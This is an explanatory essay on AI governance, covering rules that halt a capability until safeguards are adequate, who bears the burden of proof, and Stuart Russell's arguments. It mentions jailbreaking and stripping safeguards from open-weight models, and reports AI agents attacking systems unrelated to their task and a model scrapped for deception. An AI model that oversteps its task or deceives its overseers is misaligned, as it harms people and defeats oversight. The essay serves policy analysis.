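# Halting an AI capability until its safety measures are adequate: the rule and the burden of proof

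## What the rule says and how it differs from a ban

A halt rule would bar companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) from developing or using a capability further until they have shown that the safety measures for it are adequate. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as writing software or advising on laboratory work. A safety measure, or safeguard, is anything that lowers the risk from a capability, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering out misuse, monitoring users or guarding the model against theft. The researchers, campaigners and lawmakers who favour such a rule mainly have in mind frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models.

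Suppose one of these companies is partway through training a model, and its tests suggest that the model will soon be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The company has tried refusal training and filters, but its engineers report that no filter they know of reliably stops a determined user. This is an infeasibility claim, a statement that a required safety measure is impossible, not yet known to anyone, too costly or too slow. Without a halt rule, the company could use the claim as an excuse to continue. The claim counts against the company under a halt rule, because a developer that cannot build a safeguard cannot show that it has one.

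Such a claim may well be honest. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from a Washington think tank, works through almost the same case and gives two reasons why the safeguard is hard to build. First, users can "jailbreak" a model, using certain patterns of dialogue to get it to break its restrictions, and in 2024 nobody knew how to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably without making it refuse nearly everything. Second, anyone who steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can undo the refusal training.

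### The six elements

The primer is about conditional, or "if-then", commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". A company can make the promise voluntarily, or a regulator can impose and enforce it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states the rule in one sentence: if a model has capability X, developers must halt development or deployment until mitigations Y are in place. Someone applying this rule to the bioweapon case still has to decide what triggers the halt, what stops, what counts as adequate, who judges, what ends the halt, and who bears the burden of proof.

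The usual trigger is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which stronger safety measures are required. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, beyond what the tools of 2021 gave them. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's release of an equally dangerous model does not change the threshold itself. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies published at the time. The wording of a trigger also depends on when it is written. The LessWrong post argues that a commitment drafted in 2020 would have named deceptive behaviour as grounds for a pause, that models have since behaved deceptively or come close, and that companies should therefore stop now.

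Nobody can run the most direct test of whether a model has reached a threshold, which would be to give novices the model and basic equipment and see whether they produce a weapon more often than a control group without the model. The Carnegie Endowment primer lists substitutes, ranging from laboratory work on a harmless pathogen that poses similar difficulties to written questions in biology. The written tests are cheap but easier than the real task, so a poor score can show that a model is far from the threshold, but a good score is only weak evidence that the model has reached it. A later paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) adds "limit evals", the hardest tests that developers could in principle run, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can also underrate a model by prompting it badly. For these reasons, some commitments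 include a buffer and take effect when tests suggest that the capability is near. The company in the example has a model that is only approaching the threshold, so without a buffer the rule would not yet apply to it.

A rule can halt research, training, internal use or release while letting the others continue. If it covers only release, the company may finish training its model, use it internally and keep the weights on its servers, where they could be stolen. Under the Carnegie primer's stricter version, a developer that cannot put the mitigations in place should not deploy or even store the model, which probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. OpenAI calls for safeguards before deployment at its "High" threshold, and during development as well at its "Critical" threshold. METR's survey found conditions for halting deployment in nine policies and for halting development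 in eight. Only six policies had both, including that of Anthropic, which has since dropped its pledge.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, showed in November 2026 how much these stages differ. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had paused model launches, delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on further capabilities. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the last two steps. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reported that, in this modelling, the six-week training delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continued in the meantime. The 14-day wait, if repeated for every new model, pushed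 back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. These estimates are highly uncertain, but they suggest that the length of a halt is a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows which activity has stopped.

Adequacy can be defined by outcomes or by procedure. The Carnegie primer defines it by outcomes. A determined actor would reliably fail to get the weapons advice, and a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. By its own account, the company in the example fails the first part of this test. An outcome test can also be numerical. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) sketched a limit under which a system is unacceptable if its yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher.

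In nuclear power and aviation, developers use a safety case to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It sets out the objectives, the arguments that the system meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. For a weak AI model, the central argument can be that the model is incapable of causing serious harm. The company in the example will soon be unable to make that argument, so its safety case would have to rest on safeguards that it says it cannot build.

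The company's own board, an outside auditor or a regulator might judge whether the safety measures are adequate. In the process that Buhl and colleagues describe, the developer writes the safety case, an independent party reviews it and a decision-maker rules on it, though a regulator sometimes does both the review and the ruling. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, doubts that officials understand the technology well enough to decide which models are fit for release. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his alternative, which is to give competitors a week or two with each new model. Competitors have a motive to find a model's faults, but they would also gain from exaggerating them. Lifland concedes that contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so young, but would still give government the power to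 block models, arguing that companies cannot accurately weigh the risks they pose to the public.

The halt ends on the basis of evidence, not on a set date. If the company builds a working filter next month, the halt lasts a month. The company could also end it by removing the dangerous knowledge from the model, or by showing that the alarming test result was a mistake, for instance because the model had memorised similar tasks from its training data. Otherwise, the halt continues. Anthropic's training delay combined a safety condition with a date. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Anthropic tied the delay to "a higher standard of alignment and security" (alignment means getting a model to act as its makers intend) but also gave a target month, January.

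### Burden and standard of proof

The party with the burden of proof must supply the evidence and loses if it falls short. The standard of proof is how strong that evidence must be. Courts distinguish the two. According to the encyclopedia entry *Burden of Proof*, the plaintiff in most civil cases carries the burden and must prove the claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. In a criminal trial, the prosecution carries the burden and must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt.

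The burden of proof can decide a case when the evidence is evenly balanced, as a dispute over US benefits for coal miners with black lung disease shows. The Department of Labor used to decide these claims under a "true doubt" rule. Under that rule, as Justice Sandra Day O'Connor explained in the Supreme Court's 1994 opinion, the claimant won if the evidence was evenly balanced. The Court rejected the rule. According to LexPlug's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries*, a brief of the case, the majority held that federal procedure law puts the duty to persuade on whoever asks for the order, here the miner. So a miner whose doctors were exactly as convincing as the mining company's would have won under the old rule and lost under the new one.

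The burden of proof can likewise decide whether the AI company may proceed. Suppose experts are evenly split on whether its imperfect filters and its monitoring of users together keep the risk of an attack acceptably low. The company can go ahead if a regulator has to prove the model unsafe, but it has to stop if it must itself prove the model safe.

How often the burden of proof matters depends on the standard of proof. Let *p* be the judge's confidence that the safeguards are adequate, and *s* the confidence that the standard requires. If the developer has the burden, it may proceed only if *p* is greater than *s*. If a regulator must instead prove inadequacy to the same standard, the developer may proceed unless 1 − *p* is greater than *s*. When *s* is 50 percent, the outcomes differ only if *p* is exactly 50 percent. When *s* is 95 percent, they differ for every value of *p* from 5 to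 95 percent. A judge who is 80 percent sure that the safeguards are adequate would then have to halt the model if the developer had the burden, but allow it if the regulator did. Where tests are new and there is little evidence, many real disputes will fall within that range.

A safety case already places the burden of proof on the developer. Buhl and colleagues write that reviewers start by assuming the system is unsafe, and the developer has to convince them otherwise.

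### Neighbouring policies

A moratorium is a pause that ends on a set date, or when somebody decides to end it, regardless of what any one developer can show. The best-known example is the open letter of March 2023, which asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Under a moratorium, the company with the bioweapon problem stops, and so do rivals whose models have no such problem. The company could not resume early even if it built a perfect filter in the second week, and it could resume when the moratorium ended even if it had built none. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) objected that developers would have had no good use for the extra time in 2023, since the models of that day were too weak for them to learn much from. A halt rule at least gives developers a specific task, which is to build the missing safeguard.

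Under a permanent ban, the company would abandon the capability, and no later evidence would reopen the question. If the safeguard is impossible, a halt rule has the same result in practice. If the engineers turn out to be wrong about what is impossible, the halt can be lifted but the ban would remain. Bans can also be narrow. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described Amodei's ranking of possible international agreements, the easiest of which is a ban on using AI to produce biological weapons or allowing users to do so. For a developer without a reliable filter, a ban on "allowing users to do so" is hard to distinguish from a halt on release.

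A transparency duty would require the company to publish what it does about the risk. California's law SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they define and assess their capability thresholds. Under such a law, the company in the example would have to halt only if it had promised to in its framework.

Liability applies after the harm. The company could release the model, but would pay if someone used it in an attack and a court found the company at fault. The prospect of paying should make the company careful beforehand. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, relies on this when he argues that "significant liability" already pushes developers towards safety. But the victims would normally carry the burden of proof, and only after people had died. Lawmakers can combine the approaches. *Senate AI bill would let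 Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that combines a duty of care for AI firms with a federal power to block unsafe models.

Pacing is the hardest of these to separate from a halt rule, partly because people use the word for different things. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines it as moderating when AIs above a given capability level are developed in a jurisdiction. The tools include caps on the computing power used for AI research and waiting periods before a new model may help build the next one. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days as a starting point. After that, the company could use the model in its capabilities research even if the filter were still missing. Amodei defines pacing more broadly, as developers taking adequate time to safeguard their models and outside evaluators confirming that they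 have. If a model may not go forward until the evaluators confirm this, pacing in his sense is a halt rule.

### The calls of September 2026

These distinctions began to matter in practice in the second half of 2026. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. On 12 September Amodei published his essay. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Musk endorsed the essay within an hour, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman at 12:30 p.m., and Google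 DeepMind's chairman Demis Hassabis at 7 p.m.

The four had agreed to slow down but not to stop. Altman said that progress under pacing would still be rapid, though slower than it could otherwise be, and Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Altman's colleague Chris Lehane went a little further, promising in a company post to work on deciding "when and how development should slow or stop". Others rejected even the slowdown. Huamani reported that Zuckerberg thought each company should handle its own safety, and that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said market forces were enough and no new laws were necessary. Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, was pressing for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal.

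*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and adds in brackets that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a kind of halt rule, but the company is the judge and halts only once it is convinced of the danger. Doubt alone would not trigger a halt, so a company with leaky filters could adopt the same rule and continue training.

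## If the safeguard is too hard to build, should the capability be barred?

A halt rule faces its plainest test when the developer itself says that the safeguard is beyond it. Let C be a capability and M a safety measure. The argument for barring C then runs as follows:

1. C imposes a serious risk on people other than the developer.
2. The risk is acceptable only if M is in place.
3. The developer says that it cannot build M.
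4. Nobody may impose an unacceptable risk on people who have not agreed to it.
5. Therefore, the developer may not build C.

The developer's plea has some force, because we do not normally blame people for failing to do the impossible, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". But the argument requires only that the developer either build M or do without C, and doing without C is always possible. Similarly, someone who cannot pass a driving test has no duty to pass it but must not drive.

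If capability C is unacceptable without safety measure M, it is unacceptable whether the developer cannot build M, has not tried, or is lying about the difficulty. The claim that M is infeasible therefore mainly affects how long C stays barred.

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. They concern risk to other people, and a model on a well-guarded server may pose little of it. A bar on building C requires a further premise that building is itself dangerous, for example because thieves could take the weights, the model could act on its own during training, or the company would in practice be unable to resist using what it had built. Without some such premise, the argument supports only a bar on release.

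### Russell's position

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has come close to this argument several times. In July 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that nuclear power, aviation, medicines and even sandwiches must all demonstrably meet set safety criteria before anyone may deploy or sell them. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, put the duty of showing this on the provider and added, "If that's not possible, so be it." Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum that December, again asked developers to demonstrate safety rigorously to regulators before release. In both texts he rejects infeasibility as an excuse, but he proposes barring release and sale, not building.

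In his essay *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, which a blogger reproduced with hostile comments in *Red Lines* (2025), Russell says AI companies build a system first and then try to reduce its bad behaviour, which he calls making AI safe. He wants them to make safe AI, meaning systems designed so that the developer can say with high confidence what they will not do. He grants that large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, cannot demonstrably meet this requirement, but he points out that nobody accepts difficulty as an excuse in medicine or nuclear power.

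Russell later extended the point to building. *A 'global call for AI red lines' sounds the alarm*, a news report from September 2025, quotes him as saying that companies "can comply by not building AGI until they know how to make it safe". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people in every area. According to AI Brief's *Stuart Russell warns AI regulation may wait for disaster* (2026), he called in a June 2026 newspaper column for licences and minimum safety standards both before companies build frontier systems and before they release them.

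None of these texts contains the premise about consent. Russell argues from consistency that AI should face the rule that other dangerous products already face. He comes nearest to consent in an interview, Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), where he describes a demand that AGI be delayed until there is a way to make it safe that convinces scientists and that the public broadly accepts. He also says there that firms must prove their systems safe and beneficial, but that "safe" is hard to define for AI.

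Russell's answer to the problem of definition is a set of "red lines", specific behaviours that are obviously unacceptable. They include a system copying itself to other machines, breaking into other computers and advising terrorists on biological weapons. The essay takes nuclear regulation as its model. Nuclear operators have to show that the expected time before damage to the reactor core exceeds a stated minimum, which they do by analysing how failures of individual parts could combine. A regulator can then challenge the assumptions, such as whether two tubes from the same manufacturer fail independently. Taylor (2023), in *Spies, scientists, defense officials, and tech founders can't agree*, reported that the penalties Russell had in mind were immediate removal from the market and a fine of 10 percent of the developer's annual revenue. Russell told the Senate forum that staying within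 the red lines is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

### Five meanings of "too hard"

Developers can mean different things when they say that a safeguard is too hard to build, and some of these meanings support barring the capability more strongly than others.

Suppose first that M is impossible in principle. If C really is unacceptable without M, the bar on C is then permanent. But many claims of impossibility are about a stronger M than the argument requires. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book against building superintelligence, holds that a literal proof that such an AI will be good is probably impossible even in principle. Any proof depends on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, so Yudkowsky and Soares do not ask for one.

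Russell sometimes seems to think it should. In a talk to safety researchers, *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he called "provably beneficial" systems with formal mathematical guarantees the only option. Yet the essay's examples of proof are reactor analyses and drug trials, which deliver high confidence rather than certainty. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he called perfect alignment with human goals unattainable. He did not conclude that AI must stop for ever. He has long favoured a different design, in which machines remain uncertain about what people want and defer to them. An impossibility result justifies barring C only if it rules out every measure strong enough to make the risk acceptable, which takes more than ruling out perfect alignment.

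More often, the developer means that nobody yet knows how to build M. The conclusion then follows, but only until somebody finds out how. Russell applied this reasoning to Amodei's essay on pacing in September 2026. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026) reported his objection that a new aircraft enters service once it has passed its tests and the government has certified it, even if that takes more than a year. He thought slowing down to gain time for safety work was more like Boeing launching a new aircraft every year and hoping the tests would be finished.

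The blogger who reproduced Russell's essay draws the opposite lesson from aviation: the pioneers had to get an aircraft into the air before anyone could learn to make one safe, and the same will be true of fusion reactors. This is a fair point about how engineers learn, but the pioneers who died were mostly risking their own lives, as the blogger's mention of "daring young men" suggests. The argument concerns people who have not agreed to the risk. A rule can also allow experiments on small or contained systems, though it becomes much harder to defend if the missing safeguard can only be worked out on a model as capable as the one it prohibits.

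A developer may instead mean that M costs too much. Suppose C would bring benefits worth $10 billion, M would cost $12 billion, and the expected harm without M is $3 billion. Under a halt rule, the developer would give up C, and society would lose a net $7 billion. If the expected harm were $15 billion, giving up C would be a net gain of $5 billion. Someone who only compares total costs and benefits would therefore allow C without M in the first case but not in the second. The premise about consent rules out this reasoning, since the people harmed may not be the people who benefit. But it does so only if the risk is unacceptable, and most people let benefits influence what risks they accept. Older safety laws differ on how far cost may count.

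The argument that safeguards cost too much is also hard to reconcile with what the industry expects to earn. In his Senate testimony, Russell estimated the net present value of general-purpose AI at about $14 quadrillion and called current investment a rounding error by comparison. A company that believes anything close to this will struggle to argue that it cannot afford a safeguard, although it can argue that delay is expensive.

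A fourth meaning is that the developer can build M, but doing so would take too long while rivals press ahead. Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, reports Russell's account of the head of a leading AI company who feared the technology but could not slow down because rivals would overtake the company. Russell told NDTV that nearly all the leading chief executives had admitted to an enormous risk, and that in private they would say, "I wish I could stop." Amodei makes a geopolitical version of this argument, that not building the technology may leave it to authoritarian powers.

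If a rival would create the same danger anyway, one company's restraint may protect nobody. That weakens the case for a halt by a single company, but it does not make the risk acceptable to the people who bear it. When chief executives say they would like to stop but feel unable to, they are giving a reason for a rule that binds all of them, though such a rule might not reach foreign rivals.

Finally, M may be impossible for one design but not for another, which is Russell's central point. In the 2024 talk he said the industry's message was that it could not make high-confidence statements about safety and that, if regulators insisted on them, China would win. He replied that this was a problem with the technology the companies had chosen, not for the human race. He then imagined an aviation industry that had bred ever larger birds instead of building aeroplanes. In tests the birds eat the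 passengers or drop them in the ocean, and when the regulator asks the breeders to come back once they can prove the birds safe, they lobby Congress to abolish the rules.

In this case the conclusion applies to the design, not the capability. The bird breeders may not carry passengers, but anyone with a safer machine still may. Russell suggests several alternatives to the language model, including "formal oracles", which only choose the next mathematically valid step in solving a problem. He thinks it would be fairly easy to prove them safe because they could report only what follows from the information they receive, and they could still have great economic value.

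These alternatives do not yet match the systems they are meant to replace. Russell said that nobody was ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of his preferred systems, which had so far made progress in the video game Minecraft. If no safer design can deliver C, this meaning becomes the same as the second one, that nobody yet knows how. His doubts about the existing design have held up better. In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped the model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed it to be deceptive and otherwise misaligned. The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* quotes Russell's reaction: "I think it's about time." This one failure shows that, three years after his testimony, a leading developer could not count on making the design work, though it does not show that the design can never work.

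### Objections to the premises

A critic may accept that the argument is valid but deny that M is necessary. M is necessary only if every available combination of measures without it leaves the risk too high, which is a strong claim. The company with the leaky bioweapon filter might instead offer the model only to vetted laboratories, or remove the dangerous material from the model's training data. A lawmaker can meet this objection by specifying the result and letting the developer choose the method. The developer may then replace M with anything that works as well, but must show that it does.

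The replacement safeguard also has to exist. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reported Russell's view that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models, those whose weights anyone may download, and that nobody can contain such software once it is out. He suggested building an unremovable security lock into chips instead. In the version he gave the Senate, the hardware would not run any program that did not carry its own proof of safety. He admitted that this would be "a huge lift" for governments, industry and users. Until the chips are in use, a developer cannot cite them as the reason its open model is safe.

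Another objection is that the risk may be acceptable without M. Nobody can settle this without a limit on acceptable risk. According to The New World's *Germansplaining*, Russell suggested in a Munich talk that people might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction from AI, about the same as from an asteroid, while some chief executives put the risk nearer one in ten. He concluded that the industry was off by a factor of ten million. The comparison is rough. If the asteroid figure is for a single year and the executives' figure covers a century, the factor drops to about 100,000. Even then, the gap is so large that the choice of limit hardly matters for anyone who believes the executives' estimate.

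For most systems there is no such estimate, and here the objection is stronger. Russell told the Senate that nobody knew how to write a criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence, or how to identify their precursors. A rule written today will therefore bar some harmless systems or miss some dangerous ones. A developer that thinks its system is harmless should present evidence that M is unnecessary, and the difficulty of building M is not such evidence. Some policy bodies do take difficulty into account. In an article on behavioural red lines, the World Economic Forum (2025) wrote that the mix of rules applied before and after the event might depend on the severity of the harm and the "feasibility of prevention". If feasibility is given much weight, the hazards that nobody knows how to prevent would face the fewest checks in advance.

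The premise about consent covers only "unacceptable" risks, so it doesn't prohibit driving, even though every driver endangers pedestrians who never agreed to it. But somebody has to decide which risks are acceptable, and a developer cannot ask eight billion people. The practical substitute is a public decision, such as a limit set by a legislature. This is weaker than individual consent and does little for people in countries that had no part in the decision, but it involves more consent than a limit the developer sets by itself.

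Opponents of a technology, or a rival with a different product, could also demand M in bad faith because they know that nobody can build it. Their motive does not decide whether M is necessary, since they can still be right about a danger. The demand is more likely to be a pretext if M answers no specific harm, if only some developers have to meet it, if the authorities set the standard after they knew who would fail it, or if those who demand M would still oppose C once somebody built M. Developers can act in bad faith too, since a developer that expects infeasibility to excuse it has little reason to look hard for a solution. Russell expects that refusing this excuse would push developers to research how to make AI predictable and controllable.

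The most difficult objection is that C may be inseparable from a general-purpose model. The abilities in an AI model draw on the same knowledge, so barring one is harder than prohibiting a particular chemical plant and leaving the rest of the industry alone. Russell's testimony cites an experiment with a drug-discovery system, which has to predict which molecules are poisonous in order to avoid them. The researchers had only to reverse that goal, and in less than six hours the system generated 40,000 molecules, some of which it predicted to be more toxic than known chemical warfare agents. Nobody could have removed its ability to find poisons without damaging its ability to find medicines. A language model that can explain virology to a medical student presents the same problem. If C cannot be separated from the model, barring C means barring the model, and society loses everything else the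 model could do.

Where a model's useful and dangerous abilities are inseparable, the developer can still keep the model and restrict who uses it and for what. This works reasonably well when the model stays on the company's servers. It fails for open-weight models, because their guardrails are "trivially easy" to remove, as Russell told the Senate forum, and it does not help against theft or against a model that acts on its own. In those cases the only consistent reply is to give up the useful abilities along with the dangerous ones. Russell accepts that loss for systems that give guidance on biological and chemical weapons, which he thinks cannot be allowed to remain on the market, whatever else they are good for.

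If C cannot be separated from the model's useful capabilities, barring it may mean a very large loss, so the other premises need stronger support. A vague worry about C does not justify giving up a model that would also find medicines. But if the risk is unacceptable, the model's other uses do not reduce it. The objection is therefore strongest against a bar on building the model and weakest against a bar on open release, which would still allow the developer to offer controlled access.

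### A worked case: text generators and detection tools

In 2023 Alistair Knott and co-authors, including Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, suggested a halt rule for a less dramatic risk. Their paper, *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms as a condition for public release*, proposed requiring any organisation to demonstrate a reliable way of detecting its model's output before releasing the model. The detection tool would be open to the public, so that a teacher or an editor could check whether the model had written a text. A footnote to Russell's Senate testimony cites a report by the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, that makes the same proposal.

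Knott and his co-authors thought reliable detection was technically feasible, so they did not argue from infeasibility. That argument becomes relevant if they were wrong, and developers soon had evidence that they might be. In January 2023 OpenAI had released a classifier, a program meant to detect AI-written text from its style. By OpenAI's own figures, it correctly flagged 26 percent of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human ones. Suppose a school uses it to check 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. It would flag 26 of those and 81 essays by honest students, so about three in four of the flagged students would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the tool in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

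*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan et al., 2023) gives a theoretical reason to expect trouble with this approach, by proving a limit on any detector. The limit depends on *d*, the total variation distance between AI-written and human-written text, which runs from 0 when the two are statistically identical to 1 when they never overlap. The probability that a detector ranks a random AI text as more machine-like than a random human text is at most ½ + *d* − *d*²/2. When *d* is 0.1, even the best possible detector ranks the pair correctly less than 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As models write more like people, *d* shrinks, though longer texts are easier to classify because small differences add up.

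Watermarking avoids part of the problem by deliberately making the model's text differ from human text. In a common version, a secret key divides the vocabulary into two halves before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of human text, about 100 should be favoured, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 140 is nearly six standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million human texts. The method needs a fairly long text, and it fails if the user has another model reword the result. A provider can also keep a record of everything its model writes and search it on request, though this somewhat reduces users' privacy.

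In this case, "too hard" meant several things. Perfect detection of every reworded sentence may be impossible in principle. Detection from style alone could not be made reliable, but watermarks and records offered other approaches. Competition was another obstacle. In August 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had had a working text watermark for about a year, and that in a company survey nearly a third of ChatGPT users said it would put them off. OpenAI also worried that a watermark would stigmatise people who use the model to write in a second language. Google, meanwhile, had put a text watermark into its Gemini models, and a test on about 20 million responses found no loss of quality that users noticed. After that, a developer could no longer plausibly say that it was unable to watermark text, though it could still say that a determined user would get round the mark.

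The argument for barring release is weaker here than in the bioweapon case, because the harm is spread over many small deceptions and it is hard to say at what point it becomes unacceptable. The risk is still real. Russell's forum statement cites an estimate that Russia's 2016 disinformation campaign cost about $20 million and would now cost about $1,000. But it is doubtful that M would make the risk acceptable, because a propagandist can choose an open-weight model and switch the watermark off. A detector for one company's output therefore offers little protection against those most determined to deceive. The case supports a duty to mark text as well as current methods allow. Withholding every text generator until detection is reliable would be justified only if undetected text were itself an intolerable danger, which Knott's proposal does not establish.

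The European Union chose a more modest duty. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their technical solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking into account the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. This qualification limits how good the marking must be, but a provider that marks nothing is still in breach. If a provider's watermark disappears when a user rewords the text, the provider can argue that better marking was not technically feasible. Under Knott's proposal, that provider would have had to keep its model off the market.

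The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on sale until February 2027 to comply, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on 2 December 2026. A provider that breaches the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

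## Why the burden of proof might fall on developers

The argument for barring a capability applies only if the capability is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate, and experts often disagree about both. If the evidence doesn't settle the disagreement, the side with the burden of proof loses. In the testing of AI models, that burden has usually fallen on the critics. Evaluators look for dangerous abilities, and if they find none, the company releases the model.

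In April 2023, the AI policy researcher Akash Wasil objected to a view he had heard, that companies should be free to deploy any model in which ARC Evals (the group that later became METR) could find nothing wrong. He argued in *Shifting the burden of proof* that developers should have to supply evidence that their models are safe, and that a government or government-approved body should review it. He thought such a system was worth pursuing but did not claim it was likely.

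### What developers would have to show

Wasil wanted developers to show beyond a reasonable doubt that a model is safe, though he admitted that nobody yet had a concrete account of what evidence would do that. His example of meeting this standard was a developer that fully, or nearly fully, understands how its model reaches decisions. He thought companies should have to invent the necessary tests, and that regulators should err on the side of caution until then.

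A year later, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure in *Affirmative safety* (2024). The regulator lists categories of risk and sets a limit for each, and the developer has to show that its activities keep each risk below its limit. Their example limits are one in 100,000 for a global security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, the same for AI systems escaping human control, and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. These numbers are only illustrations, and the paper doesn't specify the time period or the unit, such as a model, that they apply to. If the limit of one in 100,000 applied to each model, and companies released 20 models a year, the yearly risk could reach one in 5,000.

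The developer could offer evidence about the model's outputs, its internal workings and its training. Good behaviour across a wide range of prompts, including hostile ones, would be some evidence of safety, but a model that conceals its motives might behave well in every test. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest checking the developer's tools for looking inside models. Testers could prepare 100 models that give identical answers, some of them trained to ignore instructions when nobody is watching. The developer would have to identify those from their internal workings alone. When the paper appeared, no research of this kind had produced results that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety. The developer would also have to show that it protects its model weights, has a sound safety culture and can respond to an emergency.

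Under the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, development and deployment of an AI system that presents unacceptable risks should "cease in a safe manner until risks can be sufficiently managed". The paper endorses this recommendation, which is close to a halt rule. Wasil and colleagues would have a regulator enforce it.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also left governments to set the limits and developers to demonstrate that they stay within them. They considered inconclusive results too. Suppose a trial measures how much a model improves novices' scores on a weapons-related task, and the limit is 10 points. The best estimate is 8 points, with a confidence interval from 2 to 14. The developer passes if only the best estimate has to be below the limit, but fails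 if the upper end of the interval has to be below it. Raman and colleagues mention both tests and recommend a larger trial whenever the interval overlaps the limit. Requiring the upper end to be below the limit puts the burden of proof on the developer, because an inconclusive trial then counts against it.

They would also build in a margin of safety. For a model whose weights anyone may download, the limit might be halfway to the ability of a human expert. Some limits would apply regardless of the model's guardrails, since users could get round nearly all of them. For a risk such as misinformation, crossing a limit might lead only to restrictions on certain uses rather than a halt.

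Wasil's post was about models that already exist. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines how the duty could extend to training. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that each run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also favours requiring the safety case before development begins. Nobody can test a model that does not exist, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models, forecasts and the company's security.

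### Whoever creates a risk should justify it

A company that trains a dangerous model exposes other people to the danger and keeps much of the profit. It seems fair to make the company justify the risk, rather than make the people exposed prove it excessive. In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), Noah Sachs, a law professor, made this argument about toxic chemicals. He thought that shifting the burden highlights the moral obligations of firms that profit from activities that could cause widespread harm.

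Critics reply that this treats companies as guilty until proven innocent. The libertarian writer Ronald Bailey, whom Sachs quotes, imagined a "Federal Leaping Commission" that would license people to leap only if they could prove that no living thing would ever be harmed. In most of life, people may do as they like unless someone has a good reason to stop them, and much of what is valuable in a free society depends on that.

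Bailey's leaper, though, mostly endangers himself. Sachs accepts that lawsuits and private agreements can deal with risks to a few identifiable people, but they work badly when the harm is widespread or its cause is hard to trace. They also fail when the company could not pay for the damage. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that in court, whether it does $2 trillion of damage or $20 trillion. Criminal courts presume innocence because they can send people to prison, whereas a company that fails to get a permit loses money.

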